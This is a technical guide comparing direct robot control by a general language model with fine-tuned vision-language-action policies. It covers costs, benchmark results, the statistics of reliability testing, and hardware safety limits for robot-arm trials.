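If that is right, a model like Argon is most useful for building practice scenes. A simulator can restart from exactly the same position thousands of times, and because it tracks every object's position, it can score an attempt without a separate camera check.

The main objection is that a policy learns whatever the simulator rewards. O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, notes that a robot trained entirely on model-generated code optimises for the simulator's assumptions, while real actuators have friction, play in their gears and noisy sensors. If the simulated fingers grip slightly better than real ones, the policy may learn to hold a mug by the edge of its rim because it is quicker.

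More practice can make this worse. Suppose a thousand candidate movements all work 70% of the time in reality, and errors in the simulator randomly raise or lower each one's simulated success rate, typically by five percentage points. The best of the thousand will appear to work about 86% of the time, because the search selects the movement whose success rate the simulator overestimates most. On the real robot, it will still work 70% of the time. Domain randomisation helps, but it can't correct for an effect missing from every version of the simulation.

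The evidence so far suggests the problem is manageable for some tasks. The policies in *SimScale* worked on real objects without training on real data. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a small language model that learned to write robot code through reinforcement learning in simulation. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and it reached 76% on a real Franka arm without further training. The real test was presumably easier, since moving a policy out of simulation shouldn't improve it. The Decoder attributes the transfer to the model working through commands instead of raw camera images, so visual differences between simulation and reality hardly mattered.

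Both examples leave out much of what makes contact difficult. Stacking cubes involves touching them briefly, and the gripper holds them firmly in between. Pushing a block depends on friction throughout, and two of the three agents in ENPIRE failed at this task after succeeding in simulation.

ENPIRE also challenges Vedder's view, because its agents learned to insert pins on real robots in under two hours, with no simulator to exploit. But someone still has to help set up the checks and resets for each task, which is much the same labour that Vedder thinks won't scale. For a single valuable task that the robot can safely fail at, practising on the hardware looks like the better choice. For dozens of household tasks, simulation is easier to repeat. It then makes sense to set aside some real attempts from the start, label the failures and use them to correct the simulated scene before training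 again.

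## Choosing between direct control and a fine-tuned robot policy

A developer can train a VLA to produce the motor commands for a task instead of having Argon operate the robot. A trained VLA reacts much faster than Argon and handles delicate contact better. But someone has to demonstrate each new task, and Google gives its own VLAs only to partners. Developers can also combine the two approaches.

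### How a VLA learns and moves

A VLA is usually built on a model that already connects images with words. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on the robot itself and is built on Gemma, Google's family of small models. The VLA takes in the robot's joint readings along with the instruction and camera images.

A VLA learns to move mostly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot's arms remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms by hand, while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. By imitating these recordings, the VLA can learn skills that are hard to write down as commands, such as keeping a ribbon taut while pulling a loop through.

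A VLA normally outputs a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk. In the first version of *Gemini Robotics*, a large model in a data centre worked with a small one on the robot. Together they took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera picture into a chunk, and the robot received 50 commands a second. For the arm to keep moving without a pause, each chunk has to last at least as long as the next one takes to compute:

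0.25 s × 50 commands per second = 12.5 commands

A chunk therefore needs at least 13 commands. Longer chunks make the movement smoother, but the robot doesn't react to new pictures during a chunk, so with 50 commands it would work from an old picture for a full second.

Argon needs about seven seconds for a 500-token reply, in which time a VLA could send 350 commands. The wait doesn't matter for grasping a rigid mug, because the robot needs no new decisions once the grasp is under way, but it does for tying a bow, where the next movement depends on what the ribbon did a fraction of a second ago.

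### Adapting a VLA to a new robot or task

To adapt a VLA, the developer records demonstrations on the target robot and trains the model further on them. The number needed varies widely with the task. The first *Gemini Robotics* model passed 70% success on seven of eight short tasks with at most 100 demonstrations, or between 15 minutes and an hour of recording. For long, delicate tasks such as folding an origami fox, the team used 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task.

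Adapting to a new robot is harder than adding a task, because the same movement needs different joint angles on a different arm. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer motions learned on one robot to another, and On-Device 2 uses the same technique. Parada says On-Device 2 typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt, but this is for robots with two arms, and Parada doesn't give a success rate.

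The model card does give success rates, though it measures data in hours per task instead of examples. Google tested On-Device 2 and its predecessor on robots that neither had encountered before this last stage of training:

| Robot | Model | Success with least data | Success with most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| SO-101 | On-Device 1 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |
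| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |

The card doesn't include the number of attempts per measurement, but all eight percentages are consistent with 45. The improvement over the older model is large, but someone adapting On-Device 2 to an SO-101 can still expect it to fail about half the time. Google DeepMind also lists tasks unlike those in the training data and robots with many joints as weaknesses.

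Higher reliability has taken more work. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, where an Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets on working production lines, Gemini Robotics 2.5 and an embodied reasoning model together succeeded 96% of the time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes Apptronik's head, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real line. 凤凰网 notes that Google hasn't disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line. If the robot attempted one task a minute, a 96% success rate would leave somebody more than two failures an hour to sort out.

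### What Google's VLAs can do

In July, Google DeepMind published separate success rates for 11 tasks with Gemini Robotics 2. Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reproduces them in full, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives matching figures. The same weights controlled all three combinations of robot and hand.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
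|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
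| | Gather a varied set of tools | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Utomo concludes that the hand's extra degrees of freedom worsened results on fine work. That doesn't follow from the table, because the hands and the gripper did different tasks. Sealing a ziplock bag might be even harder with two fingers. The two light bulb tasks are a fairer comparison, since they use the same hand on much the same object. Screwing a bulb in leaves less room for error than unscrewing one, because the robot has to line up the thread and keep it aligned under pressure.

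The five scores for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts at each task. With so few attempts, a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 59%. The drop from 92% to 36% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the bottom four tasks could easily change in a second test.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% across more than 200 tasks, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西 makes clear that the gains in success are relative. A rise from 40% to 52% is a 30% gain, and a rise from 40% to 80% is a 100% gain. These ranges are for types of task, and individual tasks in DeepMind's charts changed much more:

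| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging mug down and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The dustpan success rates in the two tables, 32% in July and 52% in November, don't establish an improvement. The earlier model in the November chart scored 0% at sweeping, so either the model or the test was different from July's.

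These results show which jobs are beyond a list of simple commands. Argon might close a toolbox lid by lowering the gripper until contact, but folding trousers would take constant adjustment to the way the cloth moves. Even there, the VLA fails more often than it succeeds. For cloth and knots, a VLA is still the better choice, but developers need to plan for failures.

### How the two approaches compare

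| | Argon with action primitives | Fine-tuned VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | No demonstrations, but a calibrated harness | Up to about 200 demonstrations for simpler tasks, thousands for the hardest |
| Time between decisions | Several seconds | A fraction of a second |
| Dexterity | Rigid objects and slow contact | Cloth, ribbon and tools, with mixed success |
| Running cost | About $0.70 for ten turns without caching, on the assumptions used earlier | No published price for Google's VLAs; mainly hardware and electricity if the model runs locally |
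| New objects | Can often identify them, but may choose a bad grasp | Works best on objects like those in the demonstrations |
| Offline use | No | Yes, with a model such as On-Device 2 |
| Correcting a mistake | Change the prompt, a command or the harness | Usually record more demonstrations and train again |

General models are good at recognising new objects. Toropov (2026) writes in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that teaching a VLA to find an object by name is much harder than using separate software that outlines objects in a picture. The two approaches are more evenly matched at handling new objects. A VLA trained on many mugs may adjust to an odd handle without help, whereas Argon has to work out a grasp from one picture and may not detect a bad grasp until after the fingers close.

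Argon is easier to correct than a VLA. If Argon keeps grasping a mug 2 cm too high, the developer can see the height in the log and fix the calibration or the instruction in minutes. A VLA that makes the same mistake produces hundreds of joint commands, none of which is obviously wrong. The usual fix is to record good grasps from the positions where it fails, retrain it, and check that it can still do its other tasks. Some VLAs show part of their plans. Gemini Robotics 1.5, for instance, can break a long task into shorter segments before acting, so an engineer can tell a bad plan from a badly executed movement.

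The choice may depend first on which models a developer can access. For developers outside Google's partner programme, Toropov lists other companies' models, including π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA. These usually also need demonstrations from the developer's own robot. Toropov warns that fine-tuning may not be enough if that robot differs a lot from the ones in the original training data.

### Toloka's test of a general model on a real robot

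In October 2026, Toloka, a company that supplies training data for AI, tested whether a general model could control a robot without a VLA. Toropov describes experiments on a two-armed Trossen robot using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a classifier that picks from a set of options. The experiments included neither Argon nor a VLA, so the results are more relevant to the general approach than to Google's model.

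The two tests each used 20 fixed scenes. In the simpler test, the robot had to put a single object into a single container. In the harder one, it had to pick the named object from three and put it into the correct one of two containers. The robot's controller stayed the same throughout. It accepted positions or speeds for the gripper and returned the gripper's position with colour and depth images. Only the software that turned this data into gripper commands changed.

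One version was a classical control stack, in which separate programs find the objects, build a 3D scene and plan a path. Astra wrote the code, which took one engineer a couple of evenings, compared with several months for a small team in the past. The stack succeeded in 12 of 20 simpler scenes (60%) and 6 of 20 harder ones (30%). It was good at identifying the right object. Most failures came from situations the code wasn't written to handle, and the stack failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps.

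When Astra instead acted as the policy, choosing movements from the camera images, it succeeded in 18 of the 20 harder scenes (90%), compared with 6 for the classical stack. That gap is too large to put down to luck, though Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Each episode cost around $5, and Toloka had to adjust the setup to allow for Astra's slow replies.

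In a third version, the models chose preset motions from text descriptions. Astra succeeded in only 25% of the simpler scenes and Jev in none. Rao's mug prompt also relies on ready-made commands, but these results don't necessarily apply to it, because Argon looks at a new picture after each turn and fills in the position, height and angle of every grasp. They do suggest that removing those two features, for example by giving the model a list of fixed motions and a written summary of the scene, could make the prompt work less well.

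The same model succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes when it controlled the robot directly, while the program it wrote succeeded in 30%. Toropov attributes the program's lower success rate to the need to cover every special case in advance. A model in direct control can deal with a clamp when it encounters one. But each episode then incurs a charge, while the finished program costs almost nothing to run.

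Toloka's $5 is also a rough guide to what longer runs with Argon might cost. At the current price, it pays for about 32 turns, assuming the earlier token counts and no caching. A developer who wants Argon to make many small corrections, as a visual policy does, should budget closer to $5 than to the $0.70 for a ten-turn run.

### Letting a reasoning model direct a VLA

A VLA doesn't have to understand the whole job. In Google's combined design, Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the job and calls the VLA as a tool, just as Argon calls `grasp`. Suppose the job is to clear a table and tie up the trash bag:

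1. The developer declares the VLA as a tool that accepts a short instruction.
2. ER 2 receives the request and a video stream from the robot, and works out the steps.
3. It calls the VLA with one step, such as "put the can in the bag".
4. The VLA sends the motor commands while ER 2 watches and thinks about the next step.
5. If the step succeeds, ER 2 moves on to the next one. If it fails, ER 2 can ask for that step again without restarting the job.

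The retries matter a great deal in long jobs. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five succeed in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts. If the planner detects 80% of failures and allows one retry per step, the success rate of a step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and that of the whole job to 87%. This assumes that a failure leaves the object within reach and that the planner never classifies a success as a failure.

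Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough to decide when to start the next step, but not to catch a mug slipping from the fingers. According to Utomo, the streaming version also accepts at most one image per second. The VLA or the arm's controller therefore has to handle fast events.

DeepMind also tested how well ER 2 directs different kinds of executor. It scored 60.0% with a real VLA, up from 48.6% for the previous version, ER 1.6. The score rose from 37.4% to 42.9% with a simulated VLA, and from 63.6% to 74.0% with a person operating the robot remotely. If the tasks were the same, ER 2 did about four-fifths as well with the real VLA as with the human operator. Utomo adds that a person can make up for a vague instruction, so some of the 14-point gap may come from instructions that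 were clear enough for a human but not for a VLA. One remedy is to have the planner use the same short phrases that labelled the VLA's training demonstrations.

Argon could replace ER 2 as planner, since it can also call tools. The harness could then offer `grasp` and `place` for rigid objects, plus a VLA for tying the bag, the one step in the table job that needs it. The developer would need to collect demonstrations only for that step. ER 2 is the more natural choice when the planner has to follow live video. It was also cheaper in August, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half Argon's current price.

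### When demonstrations pay for themselves

Suppose a task needs 200 demonstrations, each takes two minutes including putting the objects back, and the demonstrator costs $50 an hour. That comes to 400 minutes of work, or about $333. At Toloka's $5 an episode, the same money would pay for 67 episodes of direct control. On cost alone, demonstrations aren't worth collecting for a task the robot will do twenty times, but they almost certainly are for one it will do every few minutes for a month.

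The calculation leaves out robot time, training and differences in success. To include success, let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *p* the chance that it works and *r* the cost of clearing up after a failure. If the robot keeps trying until it succeeds, the average cost per success is:

(*c* + (1 − *p*)*r*) / *p*

The break-even point is the cost of the demonstrations divided by the saving per success. The examples below use success rates of 90% for direct control and 60% for the VLA, and treat the VLA as free to run. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has published a comparison of Argon and a VLA on the same task.

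| Direct control, per attempt | Clearing up a failure | Direct control, per success | VLA, per success | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $1 | $5.67 | $0.67 | 67 |
| $0.70 | $1 | $0.89 | $0.67 | 1,500 |
| $0.70 | $2 | $1.00 | $1.33 | Never |

When runs are short and cheap, reliability matters more than the cost of the model. In the last row, the VLA fails so much more often that clearing up after it costs more than Argon's tokens. An eight-hour day of set-up work by an engineer, at the same $50 an hour, adds $400 and raises the first break-even point from 67 to 147 and the second from 1,500 to 3,300.

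The cost of supervision can outweigh all of this. If a person has to watch the robot, a five-minute attempt costs more than $4 in wages, so a VLA that finishes in 30 seconds may be cheaper even when the tokens for direct control cost almost nothing.

### A way to decide

1. **Check the hard limits.** If the robot has to work without a connection, or correct its movements within a second, rule out direct control by Argon. Use a VLA that runs locally or a conventional program.
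2. **Check what is available.** Find out whether a VLA that the developer can actually get supports the robot. If none does, compare direct control with code that Argon writes once and the robot runs many times.
3. **Try direct control first where failures are harmless.** Twenty attempts at a ten-turn task cost about $14 in tokens at current prices, far less than 200 demonstrations. Record the time, the cost and the reason for each failure.
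4. **Sort the failures.** A wrong position usually calls for better calibration or measurements, and a wrong object for a clearer instruction. If Argon repeatedly reaches the right place and then fumbles the contact, demonstrations are more likely to help.
5. **Train only the part that needs it.** If one step causes most of the failures, collect demonstrations of that step and let Argon or ER 2 call the resulting policy as a tool.
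6. **Recalculate with measured numbers.** Start with 50 demonstrations, test the policy on the same 20 scenes and put both success rates into the formula. Record the rest only if the robot will repeat the task often enough to pass the break-even point.

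## Testing whether the robot does the task reliably

The choice between Argon and a trained policy depends on how often each one succeeds, but Google hasn't published Argon's success rate on the mug, the pedal bin or the cornhole throw. Rao instead leads with Argon's 87% score on ERQA (Embodied Reasoning Question Answering), the highest of any frontier model.

### What ERQA measures

ERQA, which the Gemini Robotics Team released in 2025, has 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures. For example, they ask which path a gripper should follow to reach an object, whether a step has succeeded, or which point in one camera view matches a point in another. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so 87% means about 348 out of 400. A few of those are probably lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that knew 83% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 87%.

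On a real table, Argon has to work out the grasp position itself instead of choosing from a list of options. Even if it correctly decides to close on the handle, the gripper can still miss by a centimetre. Each ERQA question also stands alone, whereas a bad grasp changes what the robot has to do next. As in the table-clearing job, errors add up. If the robot couldn't recover from mistakes, a task that needs ten correct decisions, each right 87% of the time, would succeed in only 25% of attempts. Taking a new picture after every command should raise that rate, but ERQA doesn't test how well a model recovers.

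### How general models did when they controlled robots

RoboColiseum, a benchmark that uses simulated robots, gives the most direct outside comparison for Argon. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) dates the benchmark's results to 20 October, a week after Rao's post. Four general models attempted the same tasks with the same instructions and the same harness, Agent2Act. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra second with 75.99%. GPT-6.1 Sol was third and Argon last.

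Argon, which Google ranks first on ERQA, came last of four models at controlling robots, at least in this harness. But it coped with disturbances better than Sol did, and it did very well at sorting parcels, which takes a long series of steps.

All four models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, which are close to what ERQA tests. But all four did worse than Paimon, a dedicated policy, at general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. For developers with a similar problem, adding a sentence to the prompt is worth trying before more involved fixes.

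#### A simulated humanoid

In October, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, a test with physical robot arms. It followed in November with a simulated test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which it describes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). In the simulated test, language models control a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

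The ten tasks are playing a tune on a toy piano, finishing a chess game in one move, adding on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants and walking to a goal. The test measures zero-shot control with practice: for each task, the model gets five practice episodes in different scenes and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each one from a fresh copy of those files. Because practice and test are separate, a model can't improve its score by retrying a test scene.

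| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

No Gemini model is in the top three. The scores are higher than the success counts because failed episodes get credit for partial progress. Astra's 39 failed episodes averaged about 26 points each.

Astra's average also doesn't show how much its results varied between tasks. Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus, cart and walking tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Someone who wants a robot to load a dishwasher would learn much more from the dishwasher results than from the overall score of 71.

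#### Real two-armed robots

XDOF, a company that builds robot infrastructure, runs a test called Ember-0 on physical robots. The test has 16 tasks, each attempted 30 times, and six YAM robot stations can complete all 480 attempts in a day. People then mark the completed sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions.

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Each model made 480 attempts, so successes rose from about 94 to about 198, an increase far too large to be luck. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

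That comparison is between two OpenAI models, but Ember-0 may still be useful to someone copying Rao's mug task, because the file name of Rao's video, `yam_control`, suggests that Google used the same make of arm. The result also shows how quickly these figures go out of date. A developer who ruled out direct control in September because of a 20% success rate would have had good reason to test again in November.

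#### An index of many benchmarks

Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines results from several benchmarks into its Robot Intelligence Index. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first and another language model ranks second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robot control.

The ratings work like those in chess. If one model leads another by *D* points, the odds are 10^(*D*/400) to 1 that it will outscore the other on the same benchmark. Astra's rating of 2051 is about 800 points above that of π0, the leading VLA in October 2024, so the odds are about 100 to 1 that Astra will outscore π0.

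Playground rates Gemini 4 Carbon 70 points above Gemini 4 Argon, which gives Carbon odds of about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance, of outscoring Argon on a given benchmark. The gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra was much larger, at 317 points, or odds of about 6 to 1.

Better coding explains only part of that gain. Across 21 language models, robot ratings mostly follow coding scores. Carbon's rating is close to what its coding scores predict, but GPT-6.2 Astra's is 382 points higher than its scores predict. Playground suggests some labs are now training their general models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't settle the cause. If so, developers can't assume that the best Gemini model for code will also be much better at controlling a robot arm.

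A model can have a high rating and a low success rate, because it can outscore π0 nearly every time and still fail most of its attempts. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, 43% of tasks now have a policy that succeeds at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier.

### RoboDojo-RC and a score of 97%

Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, runs RoboDojo-RC, a version of an academic benchmark. According to its profile at the investor Y Combinator, models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on hardware. This claim helps sell Robocurve's services, but the original benchmark supports it.

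*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested ten VLAs and similar policies on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. Each policy had 100 demonstrations per task to learn from and made ten attempts at each task. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts. People controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time, so the hardware could do all the tasks.

Playground reports that the top language model completes about one in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per completed task. These figures appear to include failed attempts, since Playground predicts they will fall to about 3 minutes and $12 if the model succeeds nine times in ten. That would mean each attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. In Toropov's simpler pick-and-place test, Astra's tokens cost less than $6 per success.

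Robocurve's results also include a comparison with Dream-1, a dedicated robot model, and a figure of 97% over 120 trials. The 97% can't be a plain success rate, because the robot succeeded in only 12 (60%) of the 20 trials that involved putting the cap on a pen. Even if it had succeeded in the other 100, its success rate would be 112 out of 120, or 93.3%.

Partial credit is the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues publish two numbers for every task, a success rate and a score that includes completed sub-steps. The two can be far apart:

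| Policy and task | Success rate | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, standing bottles up | 50% | 72 |
| π0.5, filling a pen holder | 0% | 28 |
| X-VLA, standing bottles up | 0% | 37 |

If the other 100 trials were perfect, the eight pen-capping failures would have to receive an average of 55% credit for Robocurve's average to reach 97%. That is plausible, because π0.5's failures with the bottles averaged 44%. A robot might get most of the credit for picking up the pen and lining up the cap, then fail to push it on. RoboDojo-RC may not use exactly the same rule, but anyone comparing its 97% with a success rate from another test would first need to know how it scores partly completed trials.

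Partial credit is useful during development because it shows whether a change to the harness gets the robot closer to finishing. But a pen left without its cap counts as a failure when a developer is deciding whether to rely on the robot.

### What seven in a row proves

Short runs of successes are easy to overrate. Suppose a developer plans seven attempts and all seven work. If each attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts don't affect each other, the chance of that result is *p*⁷. This equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.65, so a robot with a true success rate below about 65% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding all seven times. That 65% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate. Seven perfect attempts are good evidence that the robot usually succeeds, but a robot that fails one time in four would still have about a 13% chance of producing them.

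The evidence is much weaker if the developer keeps going until a run of seven appears. Let *N*(*n*) be the chance that *n* attempts contain no such run. For the first run to end exactly at attempt *n*, there must be seven successes, a failure just before them, and no run in the *n* − 8 attempts before that. So for *n* of at least 8:

*N*(*n*) = *N*(*n* − 1) − (1 − *p*) *p*⁷ *N*(*n* − 8)

The calculation starts from *N*(0) to *N*(6), which all equal 1, and *N*(7) = 1 − *p*⁷. For 40 attempts, it gives:

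| True success rate | Seven out of seven planned attempts | At least one run of seven in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 70% | 8% | 67% |
| 80% | 21% | 92% |

A robot that misses three throws in ten has about a two-in-three chance of hitting seven in a row at some point in 40 throws. The number of throws behind the seven cornhole hits is unknown, so 40 is only an example. To measure how reliable the final version of the throw is, Google would have to stop correcting it, choose a number of throws in advance, and count every hit and miss.

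The number of attempts to plan depends on the success rate the developer wants to demonstrate and the number of failures to allow for:

| Failures | To show at least 80% | To show at least 90% | To show at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 attempts | 29 attempts | 59 attempts |
| 1 | 22 attempts | 46 attempts | 93 attempts |
| 2 | 30 attempts | 61 attempts | 124 attempts |

These figures also use 95% confidence. The developer has to choose a row before testing starts, because starting with 29 attempts and extending the test to 46 after a failure gives the robot two chances to pass.

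Small numbers of attempts also make success rates on individual tasks vary widely between runs. When Chen and colleagues ran their whole real-robot test three times, π0.5's average success rate varied by only about one percentage point. But its success rate at storing an object in a safe typically varied by 23 points, with ten attempts per run.

### A test procedure for one task

Testing the mug-and-napkin task requires no special equipment beyond the arm and its harness. A ten-turn run costs $0.70 in tokens without caching, so 48 attempts cost about $34. Paying someone to reset the table will probably cost more.

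1. Finish tuning first. Once the counted attempts begin, the prompt, harness, camera calibration, model and thinking level should all stay the same, and any change starts a new count. Use object positions that didn't come up during tuning. Chen and colleagues recheck leaderboard entries on hidden layouts and reject any whose success rate there differs significantly from the public one.

2. Write down what counts as success. The definition from the labelling example will do, with a time limit of, say, five minutes. The rule should also cover second tries. If Argon drops the mug and picks it up again within the five minutes, that could reasonably count, but a restart by the developer shouldn't. Record partial progress in a separate column.

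3. Fix the number and order of attempts, and decide what would make one invalid. A power cut is a fair reason to discard an attempt, while a failed grasp isn't. An API error should normally count as a failure, because it will also happen in regular use. Shuffle the order so that one mug doesn't get all the morning light.

4. Vary the objects and the lighting. Four mugs, three lighting conditions and four starting positions make 48 combinations. Chen and colleagues found in simulation that changing backgrounds, clutter, objects and lighting cut π0.5's score from 20.9 to 5.8, and the overall leader's from 22.0 to 1.6. General models have related problems. In RoboColiseum, noisy or partly blocked camera images lowered all four models' scores, though Sol lost about three times as much as Argon.

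5. Count every human intervention. If someone nudges the mug, frees a stuck gripper or gives Argon a hint, the attempt is no longer an autonomous success. Log what the person did and how long it took. Putting the objects back between attempts isn't an intervention, but the minutes belong in the results, because someone or something will have to do that job in regular use too.

6. Record time, model calls and cost for failures as well as successes. In a RoboColiseum experiment, removing feedback about how far the arm had missed its commanded position cut the success rate from 90% to 80%, which could be a single extra failure in a small test. But the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. A developer who recorded only successes would have missed most of the damage.

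7. Keep the video, pictures and commands from every attempt, and note why each failure happened. *RoboEval* (2025) found that policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways, with some struggling to line objects up and others to coordinate two arms. Those problems need different remedies, so the success rate alone doesn't tell a developer what to fix.

Ideally, the person judging the videos doesn't know which version of the software was running. Chen and colleagues use three judges who score each attempt independently. A single developer can instead ask a colleague to look only at the final pictures.

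If Argon succeeds in 44 of the 48 attempts, the developer can report a success rate of 92%, with a lower bound of about 82%. Both figures apply to the whole mix of mugs, lighting and positions. Each mug has only 12 attempts, so even 12 successes with one mug would give a lower bound of 78% for that mug. If all four failures involve the same mug, that mug needs its own test.

### Comparing two versions

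A developer can best find out whether Carbon is better than Argon, or whether the grid on the camera picture helps, by running both versions on the same 48 combinations. Chen and colleagues reproduce a layout by laying a see-through picture of it over the live camera view and moving the objects until the two match. The developer can do the same with one saved photo per combination. Alternating between versions also keeps slow camera drift from giving one an advantage.

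Only the combinations where one version succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. Suppose the versions get different results on ten of the 48. If they were equally good, each of those ten would be like a coin toss. A split of at least nine to one would then occur about 2% of the time, so seeing one is fairly strong evidence of a difference. A split of at least seven to three would occur about 34% of the time, so a developer who got seven to three could choose the cheaper version or run more attempts.

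## Keeping people and hardware safe during a run

Dozens of test attempts give a robot many chances to hit something, so the developer needs limits that still work when Argon is wrong, slow or disconnected. Argon may misjudge an object's height from a picture and send a command based on that mistake. During a seven-second wait for a reply, the gripper can travel 70 cm at 10 cm/s, Rao's sample speed for `goto`. If the connection drops during the move, Argon can't send a correction.

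In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but together they help prevent accidents. The safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If a workspace limit and a collision check both rely on the same wrong table height, they will let the same unsafe move through.

### Limits outside the model

The emergency stop should be a physical button that acts on the motors without going through Argon, the harness or the network. Rao's command list has no stop command, and adding one would hardly help, because Argon would have to detect the problem and reply first. Many small robot arms have no brakes and will drop, along with whatever they are holding, when the power is cut, so it is worth trying the button with the gripper empty before the first run.

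Speed and force limits should be set in the arm's controller, where no command can raise them. Rao's sample commands include a `speed` value, so Argon sets the speed unless the server caps it. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving at 0.5 m/s has 25 times the energy of one moving at 0.1 m/s. 中财网 reports that China's first national standards for humanoids limit them to 0.5 m/s near people.

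A slow arm can still crush a hand against the table, so it needs a force limit too. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share space with people, gives 140 newtons as the most force a robot should apply to a trapped hand and 65 newtons as the most it should apply to a face.

The allowed workspace is usually a box that the gripper must stay inside. The status report in Rao's prompt has a `workspace` field, so Argon can read the limits, but the server has to enforce them. The server should check the whole path, not just the end point, and allow for the arm's elbow and anything in the gripper, such as a spoon, which can stick out 10 cm below the fingers.

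A collision check compares the planned path with a model of the robot and its surroundings, so it misses anything absent from the model, such as a hand that has just reached in. Rao's `goto` has a simpler precaution, `arc_z=0.14`, which presumably raises the gripper to 14 cm on the way, enough to clear a mug but not a tall bottle.

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed once the area was clear. But the streaming version processes at most one image per second, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m between images. Google DeepMind says its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In a trial, the simplest protection is to keep everyone out of the arm's reach. If people have to come closer, a laser scanner or light curtain can stop the arm directly. A person should then restart it, since someone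 may still be standing where the sensor can't detect them.

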